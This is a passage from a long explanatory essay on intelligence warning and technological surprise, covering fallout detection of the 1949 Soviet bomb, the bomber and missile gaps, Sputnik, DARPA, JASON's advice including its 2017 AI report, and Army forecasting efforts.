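On 3 September 1949 a WB-29 flew from Misawa, in Japan, to Eielson air base in Alaska. One of its filter papers measured 85 counts per minute on a Geiger counter, above the alert threshold of 50. That paper would not have set off an alert under the threshold of 100 used until 1 August, but a second paper from the same flight, which measured 153, would have.

This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The air force could use a low threshold for alerts because a false alarm usually required little more than a laboratory test.

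Between 3 and 16 September the air force flew 92 special flights over an area stretching from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The aircraft collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute. After a warning from Washington, the British sent up their own aircraft as the cloud passed north of Scotland.

The Navy detected the same cloud in rainwater. At Kodiak, Alaska, rain ran off a clean aluminum roof into a tank, where technicians added a chemical that made the fine particles clump together and sink. These samples were far more radioactive than the first filter papers. Friedman and colleagues note that the Navy had asked for $80,000 to build a network of such stations, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. The comparison makes their own project look good, but the project depended on rain falling in the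 right place, which they say it always did.

The budget fight nearly stopped the work. On 12 September a panel that had been studying the program since the spring recommended cutting its research, and by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered a halt to spending. The program's managers persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order because they were analyzing evidence of what looked like a Soviet bomb.

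### How fallout dates an explosion

The CIA's *Report of Surveilance*, written on 9 September 1949, listed three possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, or gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Chemists could tell these apart by examining the fission products, the lighter atoms that form when uranium or plutonium atoms split. A volcano does not produce fresh fission products.

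Each radioactive fission product has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. The half-life of barium-140 is about 12.75 days and that of cerium-141 about 32.5 days. An explosion creates both in a known ratio, R₀. Because the barium decays faster, the ratio of barium to cerium falls as time passes. After t days it is:

R = R₀ × 2^(−t/T), where 1/T = 1/12.75 − 1/32.5

This gives T ≈ 21 days, so the ratio halves about every 21 days. To find the age of a sample, a chemist measures R and solves for t:

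t = 21 × log₂(R₀/R)

Suppose a laboratory measures a sample on 12 September and finds the ratio is 63% of its starting value. Then t = 21 × log₂(1/0.63), or about 14 days, which puts the explosion on 29 August. A 10% error in the measured ratio would move the date by about three days.

The method works even if the filter has caught only a tiny share of the debris, because a smaller sample contains less of both elements but in the same ratio. It assumes that the filter collects both equally well. The same formula predicts that the ratio of barium-140 to strontium-89, which has a half-life of about 50.5 days, halves every 17 days. *Stratospheric Fallout of Strontium-89 and Barium-140* reports the same figure from measurements made after a series of nuclear tests in 1958.

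Comparing the ages calculated from several pairs of fission products can also show whether the source was a bomb or a reactor. The ages agree if a bomb created the products in an instant, but differ if a reactor produced them over weeks or months.

Tracerlab, a private company, did most of the analysis for the air force. Los Alamos independently tested a sample and put its age at a month or less, while the Navy's laboratory dated the fission to no earlier than 24 August. Meteorologists traced the air masses backward and estimated that the explosion had occurred between 27 and 29 August. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, reviewed the evidence and agreed that it was consistent with an atomic bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

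The fallout was much less useful for locating the explosion. The panel could place it only between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a span that covers most of the Soviet Union. Later, analysts rechecked recordings from acoustic detection, which Oppenheimer's committee had thought unpromising, and found weak signals at two stations. They used these signals to locate the test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and to determine that the bomb had a yield of about 20 kilotons.

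Detecting the test still gave Washington some useful warning, because the Soviet Union still had to build an arsenal. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. But American intelligence, which had underestimated the Soviets before the test, now overestimated them. In October 1949, air force analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States, which Burr says had little to do with the real situation.

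### Seismic, acoustic and satellite detection

Air sampling became less useful after 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground, where most of the debris stays trapped. Seismometers took over much of the monitoring. An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. When both produce equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion usually produces weaker waves along the surface, so seismologists can tell them apart. Acoustic stations continued to monitor the air for explosions, and underwater microphones monitored the oceans.

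Satellites could watch areas with no ground stations. The American Vela satellites, first launched in 1963, eventually carried sensors to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The fireball is bright at first, but its shock wave heats the surrounding air, which becomes opaque and hides much of the light. As the air cools, it becomes transparent again and the brightness rises a second time.

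On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. Israel was suspected of testing a nuclear weapon, perhaps with South African help, but no government has admitted to a test. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not nuclear. The satellite's two light sensors had disagreed in a way unusual for a nuclear explosion, and the panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have knocked debris off the satellite that reflected sunlight. American aircraft searched for fallout and found none. The Naval Research Laboratory disagreed with the panel, citing underwater sounds. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that those sounds, together with radioactive iodine found in Australian sheep, pointed to a nuclear test. Their evidence makes a test more likely than the panel thought, but without a sample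 of radioactive debris nobody has proved it.

None of these methods can find a program that has not yet tested a weapon, which was the problem later in Iraq, Libya and Syria.

### China in 1964 and India in 1998

In August 1964 American satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nur, in western China, that would be ready within about two months. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment, nevertheless concluded that month that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. The analysts expected China to use plutonium and did not think it could have made enough. By late September Washington was worried enough that Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that a test might come soon, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The fallout showed that the bomb had used uranium-235, the other possible fuel, which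 China had produced at a plant the analysts had not thought was ready. As in 1949, analysts had given more weight to an assumption about the supply of bomb material than to direct evidence of progress.

The surprise in India's nuclear tests of May 1998 was the decision to test. India's basic capability was not in doubt, because it had first tested a nuclear device in 1974. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's desert test site, and the American ambassador used the evidence to press the Indian government to stop. No test followed, but the Indians learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked mostly at night, returned their equipment to its usual place by morning, and planned around the times when satellites passed overhead.

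The party that came to power in March had also given a public clue by campaigning on a promise to make India a nuclear-armed state. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, in a review for the CIA, found that American analysts had assumed Indian politicians would weigh the drawbacks as Americans would, a clear case of mirror-imaging.

Seismometers around the world picked up the explosions of 11 May within minutes. Two days later India announced two more tests, both very small, and seismologists abroad could find no trace of them.

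## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1955–1961

After 1949 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, but it still needed to know how many aircraft, and later missiles, could carry one to an American city. Between 1955 and 1961 American intelligence greatly overestimated both forces, and the supposed Soviet leads became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap.

### The bomber gap

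Western observers first saw the M-4 Bison, a four-engine Soviet jet bomber, at Moscow's May Day parade in 1954. The Soviet Union probably had only ten Bisons at the time of the next year's Aviation Day display, but its pilots apparently flew the same ten around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* (1996), analysts then estimated that up to 40 existed, because some of any bomber fleet is always under repair.

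An error in the first count carries through to any forecast built on it. Suppose a factory makes 40 bombers in its first year and raises its annual output by 40 each year. After six years it has made 840. If it starts with ten and adds ten a year, the total is 210. Before the display, the agencies had expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*, a popular account, puts the CIA's later projection at 800 by 1960.

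Mirror-imaging made the high numbers easier to believe. The US Air Force relied on long-range bombers, and analysts assumed the Soviets would want a similar fleet. In a joint estimate of March 1956, the agencies did mention that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, as they later did.

President Eisenhower had approved a new spy plane, the U-2, in 1954. It flew higher than any other reconnaissance aircraft, and officials expected it to stay out of reach of Soviet air defenses for several years. According to the Cold War Museum, the first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, was sent to photograph airfields and count Bison bombers. That month's flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. According to the C&E Museum website, the White House used the photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

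The CIA released lower production figures that November without revealing their source, so the argument continued. The agencies kept overstating bomber production until the end of 1957. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons.

### Who was surprised by Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit. It was a metal sphere slightly larger than a basketball, with a radio transmitter inside.

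American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite (Ryan and Keeley, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, 2017). In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they moved the date up to 1957. Soviet scientists discussed their plans openly, and in the summer of 1957 one of them told another scientist that the launch would come in September or October. But the CIA never had a firm date, and on 30 September it circulated a report that left the impression no launch was near. In a 1958 review, the agency admitted that it had reported the Soviets were able to launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would do so.

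Ryan and Keeley wrote in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in a favorable verdict. The introduction to David's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) lists Sputnik among the breakthroughs the United States missed. But the documents David collected support the CIA's account more than the introduction's. In the spring of 1957, for example, analysts reported construction at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and at Klyuchi, on the Kamchatka Peninsula. They thought the Soviets might use the two sites to test a long-range missile or orbit a satellite within a year.

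In 1955 Eisenhower decided not to race to launch the first satellite. He chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, although the Army offered one that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard would carry better instruments and keep the satellite program separate from military missiles. Eisenhower also wanted to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, which would open the way for reconnaissance satellites. CIA officials had argued since 1954 that coming second would damage American prestige, but he gave their argument little weight.

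On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He could not explain to them that U-2 photographs had shown him the Soviets were not far ahead in missile development. In November Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

Congress, the press and the public knew almost none of this. Only a few senior members of Congress had received the CIA's briefings on the Soviet satellite. Senator Stuart Symington demanded a special session of Congress and a "missile czar", and an Ohio congressman accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". Eisenhower tried to reassure the public but failed, and his popularity plummeted, according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). The phrase "Sputnik moment" describes this public shock, and commentators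 now also apply it to Chinese AI models. The shock forced the government into a major response, even though Sputnik had upset few of the government's planning assumptions.

### From satellites to missile forecasts

The public was right to connect the satellite with missiles. The Soviets had launched Sputnik on the rocket they were developing as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. American intelligence called this rocket the SS-6.

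Analysts estimated the rocket's power partly from the weights the Soviets announced for their satellites. The first weighed about 185 pounds. The second, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,120 pounds, which required either a third stage or a much stronger rocket. Used as a missile, the stronger rocket could probably carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. The satellites did not show that the Soviets could hit a target at that distance, because a small guidance error hardly matters when launching a satellite but can make a missile miss a city.

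In March 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have a prototype ICBM ready for use in 1960 or 1961. In December, after two Soviet missile tests and two satellites, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) gave an earlier date, predicting the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The agencies thought the Soviets might be running a "crash" program, and calculated that they could have 100 ICBMs one year after the first ten and 500 after two or three years. The March forecast was much closer to the truth.

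Eisenhower asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer, to study fallout shelters, and the panel widened its task to nuclear defense as a whole. Its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, usually called the Gaither report, reached him in November 1957. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the shelter program. The report was secret, but the *Washington Post* published its main findings in December, which allowed his critics to cite the government's own advisers.

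The agencies repeated the figures of 100 and 500 missiles in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958). They explained in a footnote that they had chosen both numbers arbitrarily, to measure what Soviet industry could do, and were not predicting a force of either size.

The agencies began to predict how many launchers the Soviets would actually have in February 1960, in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The August forecasts for mid-1963 come from CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and those for mid-1961 from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The agencies revised their figures in June 1961, in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and again in September, in CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile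 Forces* (1961). The actual numbers in the last row are from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter.

| Date of estimate | Agency | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint | 100–500 missiles possible | 500 or more missiles possible |
| August 1958 | Joint | 100–500 missiles possible | 500 or more missiles possible |
| February 1960 | Joint | 140–200 | 350–450 |
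| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | About 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | A few | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Joint | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
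| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| **Actual number** | | **4** | **91** |

Even the low end of the joint forecast of February 1960 was 35 times the number of launchers that existed in mid-1961.

### Why the forecasts were so high

When the agencies made their 1960 forecasts, they had not identified any operational launch sites outside the Soviet test range, so they relied on what the Soviets could build and would probably want. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the February forecast matched the output of one missile factory, and the high end matched the output of two.

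The analysts also calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to attack the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. Only a crash program could have produced so many, and the analysts saw no sign of one, so they predicted a smaller force. By August they had concluded that such calculations were too sensitive to their assumptions to be reliable.

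Missile tests were better evidence of how fast the program was moving. In November 1958 an expert panel led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, and it correctly concluded that the program was not a crash effort. But because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, the panel also expected them to deploy it, perhaps 400 to 500 by late 1962. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile, because the SS-6 weighed some 500,000 pounds and was too cumbersome for a large force.

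Politicians distrusted any reduction in the estimates of Soviet missile strength. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators led by Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. Estimating intentions was the right approach, but analysts knew less about Soviet intentions than about any other part of the problem.

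The Air Force had the highest forecast for mid-1963 in every estimate from 1960 on. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would pay for it. The Air Force would also operate the American ICBMs and was competing with the Army and Navy for money, so it had an institutional interest in a large Soviet threat. It may have believed its figures, but the estimates alone do not show how much this interest influenced them.

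Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the high estimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. They had some reason to believe him. They had noted in 1957 that such Soviet announcements usually reflected real achievements, and the announcement of the first ICBM test had been true.

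U-2 flights could not settle whether there was a missile gap, because they covered too little of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower considered the flights highly provocative and often refused to authorize them. A U-2 photographed the test range at Tyuratam in August 1957, but David found that none did so again until 1959. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

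In August 1960 Army intelligence objected that the other agencies were ignoring negative evidence, which led them to overestimate the Soviet force. How much a failed search proves depends on how much of the country the searchers have seen. If there are n launch complexes, each with the same independent chance c of being in a photographed area, the probability of missing them all is:

P = (1 − c)ⁿ

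As late as June 1961, the joint estimate assumed 10 to 15 Soviet missile complexes. The Army and Navy dissented, correctly putting the force at no more than a few launchers. If there had been ten complexes, a search with a hypothetical 20% coverage would have had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing them all. With 50% coverage, the chance would have been about 0.1%.

### Corona and Penkovsky

Corona was a secret reconnaissance satellite run by the CIA and the Air Force. It dropped its exposed film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught by its parachute. After a long series of failures, the first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. More satellites returned film in the summer of 1961.

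By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. Analysts could use the test-range installations as a guide because they looked much like the launch sites in the field. The agencies listed five confirmed or possible complexes, including two they had not previously suspected, and ruled out many other locations. At the low end of their estimate, only one complex was operational. They cut the estimated force from 50–100 launchers to 10–25.

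The new information also improved the forecast for mid-1963, because analysts now knew roughly how many complexes were under construction and how long construction took. For the high end, they assumed that eight complexes were under construction and that the Soviets would start four more by the end of the year, with eight launchers at each. Adding about 25 existing launchers gives 12 × 8 + 25 = 121. For the low end, they assumed six complexes under construction, two more to come and ten existing launchers, which gives 8 × 8 + 10 = 74. They rounded the range to 75–125, and the actual number was 91.

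Another source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who began passing secret documents to Britain and the United States in the spring of 1961. He told his contacts that Khrushchev was exaggerating Soviet missile strength. Gresham, a military writer, reports that the September estimate used some of Penkovsky's material. Parkinson and Potter credit a combination of agents, intercepted communications and photographs with settling the question. The U.S. government has blacked out much of the estimate's information about its sources, so Penkovsky's contribution is hard to judge. The Soviets arrested him in October 1962 and later executed him.

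### What the scare bought

John F. Kennedy had attacked Eisenhower over the missile gap since 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed him that summer. The briefing may not have given him reason to change his mind, since in August the CIA still predicted 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority that October.

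The strongest evidence that the alarm did some good is what the government did in 1958. Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. Congress also more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget, from about $40 million to $134 million. The Defense Department set up ARPA, an agency for advanced research.

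The Navy also accelerated Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire while submerged, and the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960. The Soviets could not easily find a submarine at sea, so they could not expect to destroy the American nuclear force in a surprise attack. This gave both sides less reason to strike first in a crisis.

None of these measures depended on the Soviets having hundreds of launchers. Most of them were responses to Sputnik, which was real, and Polaris was a good investment whether the Soviets had 50 launchers or 500. Congress might have funded Polaris more slowly without the scare, but the inflated estimates had more effect on decisions about how many missiles to build. Gresham writes that the head of SAC pressed for 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Kennedy expanded the Minuteman and Polaris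 programs in March 1961, before the agencies had corrected their estimates, and did not reverse the expansion after they did.

By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had well over a hundred ICBMs and the Soviet Union a few dozen. Many historians think Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba partly to offset this American lead. The Soviets then built hundreds of ICBMs during the 1960s. American expansion probably encouraged this buildup but is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since after the correction of September 1961 the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers.

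## Agencies created to prevent surprise, from 1958

On 7 February 1958, four months after Sputnik, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became DARPA when it added "Defense" to its name in 1972. While the intelligence agencies were trying to find out what the Soviet Union was building, ARPA's founders hoped to avoid surprise by finding new capabilities first. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* still describes the agency as a commitment "to never again face a strategic technical surprise". The agency later also aimed to surprise America's adversaries.

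### How DARPA works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays universities, companies and other government bodies to do its research. *DARPA's Innovation Model*, a presentation by the head of one of the agency's offices (Grayson, 2020), gave a budget of about $3.5 billion a year and a staff of about 100 program managers, or roughly $35 million a year per manager.

Program managers usually stay for three to five years. They propose their own programs and choose the teams to carry them out. The turnover brings in people with recent expertise and makes it easier to end a failing program, since the person who started it will soon leave. Short terms can also tempt managers to choose work that will show results before they go.

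Every program has an end date and needs good answers to eight questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. They include what the program is meant to do, how people do it today, what it will cost, and how to tell halfway through whether it is working.

DARPA expects many of its programs to fail, but it argued in a 2018 description of its approach that the portfolio as a whole would deliver. Suppose it runs 20 independent programs, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the agency will usually have a success to show. To prevent a surprise, however, one of the 20 must also cover the technology that an adversary is secretly developing, and a high chance of at least one success does not make that more likely.

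### Stealth aircraft

Stealth is among the best evidence for DARPA's approach. A radar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest range R at which a given radar can detect an aircraft therefore follows:

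R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Here σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar back toward the source. Halving σ shortens the detection range by only 16%. Cutting the range from 200 km to 20 km requires making σ 10,000 times smaller. Engineers had to design the aircraft's whole shape around radar to achieve this, because adding a coating to an existing aircraft was not enough.

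DARPA began asking aircraft companies for ideas in 1974, after Soviet-made missiles had shot down many Israeli aircraft the year before. At Lockheed, the mathematician Denys Overholser calculated how an object's edges scatter radar waves, using equations that the Soviet physicist Ufimtsev had published in 1962. The computers of the time could not handle curved surfaces, so Overholser's team wrote a program that predicted the radar cross-section of shapes made of flat panels. The designers then angled the panels to deflect the waves away from the radar.

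Lockheed's model beat a rival from Northrop at a New Mexico test range in 1976, and a small test aircraft, Have Blue, flew the following year. The Air Force turned the design into the F-117, which first flew in 1981. The National Academies credit it with a decisive role in the 1991 Gulf War. Congress's auditors later found that its bombs had hit their targets 41 to 60% of the time, rather than the 80% the Air Force had claimed, but Iraq did not shoot down any F-117s.

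DARPA clearly helped the United States build a stealth aircraft first. But in doing so the United States inflicted a surprise rather than prevented one, as there is little sign that the Soviet Union was about to build such an aircraft itself. Open-source intelligence also contributed, because Lockheed had Ufimtsev's equations from a 1971 US Air Force translation.

DARPA's failures get less attention. During the Vietnam War it ran Project AGILE, a secret program to support American operations there, which Defense Media Network describes as naive, poorly managed and amateurish. In 1965 the deputy secretary of defense came to favor abolishing DARPA. Unlike AGILE, the technologies that DARPA should have pursued but never did left no records, and those misses matter most for an agency meant to prevent surprise. A fair test would be to list the surprises since 1958 and count how many DARPA had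 worked on beforehand, but the usual histories start with its successes.

DARPA's clearest contribution to warning may be its early work on detecting nuclear tests, including the Vela satellites. In July 2026 its website listed six technical offices and the same basic mission.

### JASON

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government since about 1960. They hold security clearances, so agencies can show them secret programs. WAMC, a public radio station, reported in 2019 that the group had about 60 members, who kept their ordinary jobs and met each summer to work on problems for the military and the intelligence agencies. JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 DARPA, then its main sponsor, wanted a say in choosing them, and the two ended their relationship when JASON refused.

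An agency that funds improbable ideas, in case a rival develops them first, needs outsiders who can tell it when an idea is probably impossible. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) describes JASON's record of both developing technical ideas and "lambasting" them. In 1997 JASON reviewed the idea of a hafnium bomb and was skeptical. The nucleus of a hafnium-178 atom can hold extra energy for decades. A gram of hafnium in this state stores about as much energy as 300 kg of TNT, and some physicists hoped to release it on demand. In 1999 researchers in Texas reported that they had released some of the energy with X-rays from a dental machine. In 2001 a team at Argonne National Laboratory tried much stronger X-rays and saw no effect. DARPA funded work on the idea anyway, until Congress cut off the money.

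### JASON's report on AI

In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON whether researchers were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which, unlike systems built for specific tasks, would be able to do any intellectual task a person can. JASON largely answered no in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The group expected AI to be part of most future defense systems but called AGI "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to defense. It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest and put more into AI that helps people do their work. It also wrote that claims that AI posed an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

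JASON based this view on how recent successes were achieved. In 1997 a newspaper predicted that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would be a sign of something like real intelligence. A computer beat a champion in 2016, but it used neural networks and fast search, with no breakthrough in general reasoning.

Five months after the report appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Companies trained larger and larger versions, and by 2023 a single model could write software, pass professional exams and discuss photographs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt such models for defense.

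JASON had described the AGI research of its day fairly, but its advice aged badly because it treated AGI as a small, separate field. JASON had told the Pentagon to track and fund deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a great deal of data, and the general abilities came out of that work. The group came close to seeing this. It used a street scene to illustrate the limits of AI, writing that no current system could discuss whether one person in the picture would put money in another's tip bag, but that a large enough data set might make this possible. It was also right that only organizations with large data sets and many processors could do much of the leading research, and that neural networks would be hard to verify.

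The hafnium and AI studies reflect the same skepticism. A skeptical panel, like an analyst who needs strong evidence to raise an alarm, will usually be right but may miss the rare technology that works.

### JASON's contracts and a rival panel

In March 2019 the Pentagon canceled its plans for a new JASON contract two days before the old one expired. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon offered to pay for a single study but dropped the arrangement that let other agencies commission work, and would not explain why. That December the Federation (2019) reported that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to keep an arrangement with JASON. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million.

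MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, manages JASON. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave MITRE a one-year order worth up to $7.0 million for this work, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts. The notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* invited interest in a follow-on contract because MITRE's was due to expire on 27 August 2026. The notice gives JASON's membership as about 70.

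MITRE also manages Project Meridian, a panel that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created on 30 September 2026 to work out which capabilities the military will need over the next 10 to 20 years. Its leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026) reports that SpaceX had received more than $8 billion in defense contracts that year. In October the Pentagon said that MITRE, not the panel's leaders, was responsible for the recommendations. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, arguing that the panel was illegal and that its members could profit from their own advice. Executives may know more than academics about what industry can build, but they also have a stake in what the government buys, as the Air Force did when it estimated Soviet missiles. The panel's findings are due in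 January 2027.

### Foresight programs

Other programs tried to identify important technologies before anyone turned them into weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency's Defense Warning Office supplied the list of four types of surprise given earlier. In 2005 a National Academies committee working for the agency proposed grading each technology by how easily an adversary could obtain it, how mature it was and how much harm it could do. Pentagon advisers later recommended a separate office to give senior leaders both warnings and options for responding.

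IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, tried to automate part of this work. In 2011 it started the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) program. Research teams built software to scan millions of papers and patents, in English and Chinese, for signs that a field was emerging. They could test the software by giving it only documents published before a certain date and comparing its predictions with what happened later.

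In 2016 one of the teams, led by Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University, published results from software meant to predict which technical terms would have a lasting impact. It used 3.8 million full-text articles and 48 million records containing only details such as authors and citations. The full texts were more useful than the records, even though there were far fewer of them, and using both worked best.

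This was real progress, but a term can become common in the literature without having military importance. Secrecy is a bigger problem. If a government classifies a promising field, its scientists stop publishing, and software that ranks fields by growth in publications will rank that field lower just as it becomes dangerous. Detecting such a silence is a separate and error-prone task, as the wartime German misreading of American chemistry journals shows.

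Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, took a less mechanical approach. In *Strategic Latency*, Davis and Nacht (2018) define strategic latency as a technology's potential to serve either peaceful or harmful ends. The idea is close to dual-use, but they put more emphasis on what would lead people to turn a technology into a weapon, which they doubt models can predict. An earlier workshop, summarized in the laboratory's *Strategic latency and warning*, brought in business experts, who thought that knowing the people involved might matter more than deep knowledge of any one technology.

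Two chapters in the Davis and Nacht volume are especially relevant to false alarms. Wes Spain examines biological threats and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and argues that intelligence agencies have incentives to exaggerate some dangers and ignore others. Ron Lehman uses Sputnik to argue that the ability to respond well matters more than reacting to every advance that might become a threat.

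Some of the government's long-range work has since ended. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it was closing the group that published a forecast of global trends every four years. Earlier that year the Pentagon had ordered its Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, to close.

### The Army's own scientists

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) examines whether the Army's own research and expertise can protect it from surprise, and concludes that the risk can be reduced but not eliminated. Handel was more hopeful in 1987, writing that good intelligence could avert technological surprise even though other strategic surprises almost always succeed.

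The committee found no significant gaps in the Army's core scientific expertise, but it did find a disconnect between the Army's scientists and its decisions. In 2018 Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, predicted that drones would spread rapidly on the battlefield. He told the committee that his only mistake was expecting this to happen later than it did. The committee judged that Ukraine's use of small drones against Russian forces still surprised the United States. It found no substantive evidence that the Army's forecasting work was integrated with its research.

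The laboratory does about 90% of the Army's early-stage research, and its deputy director said its main goal was to get results to soldiers as fast as possible. The committee thought this goal favored near-term projects over work that might prepare the Army for something unexpected. It also tested the main research programs against scenarios of future war and judged the programs sufficient for the futures that planners could already foresee. The committee had written the scenarios itself, so this was a weak test of how the programs would cope with a real surprise.

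The committee recommended that the Army:

- connect its forecasting to research funding, and track ideas so that leaders actually consider them;
- give senior scientists a stronger role in linking the two;
- review projects in fields where private companies spend far more than it does, and decide more carefully when to lead research and when to adopt what others have made;
- hire and train people to work across organizational boundaries. Fewer than 10% of the 30-odd job advertisements it checked listed collaboration as a desired skill.

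The advice about private companies has a limit. The National Academies point out that the government is the only buyer for many defense technologies, so the Army cannot count on the commercial market to develop them.

The Army was already reorganizing when the report came out. In October 2025 it merged its Training and Doctrine Command with Army Futures Command, which oversaw most of this research. In 2026 the Pentagon also announced a common framework for measuring the performance of its in-house laboratories, in the release *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Its effect will depend largely on what it measures. The National Academies had warned that counting the projects a laboratory hands over to other organizations discourages its scientists from being entrepreneurial.

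The committee also suggested that the Army rehearse its response to a technological surprise, as it already rehearses military operations. A rehearsal could widen the response margin by shortening the time leaders need to assess a warning and decide what to do, though it would not help detect a weapon sooner.

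## Known weapons used in unexpected ways, from the 1973 war to drones

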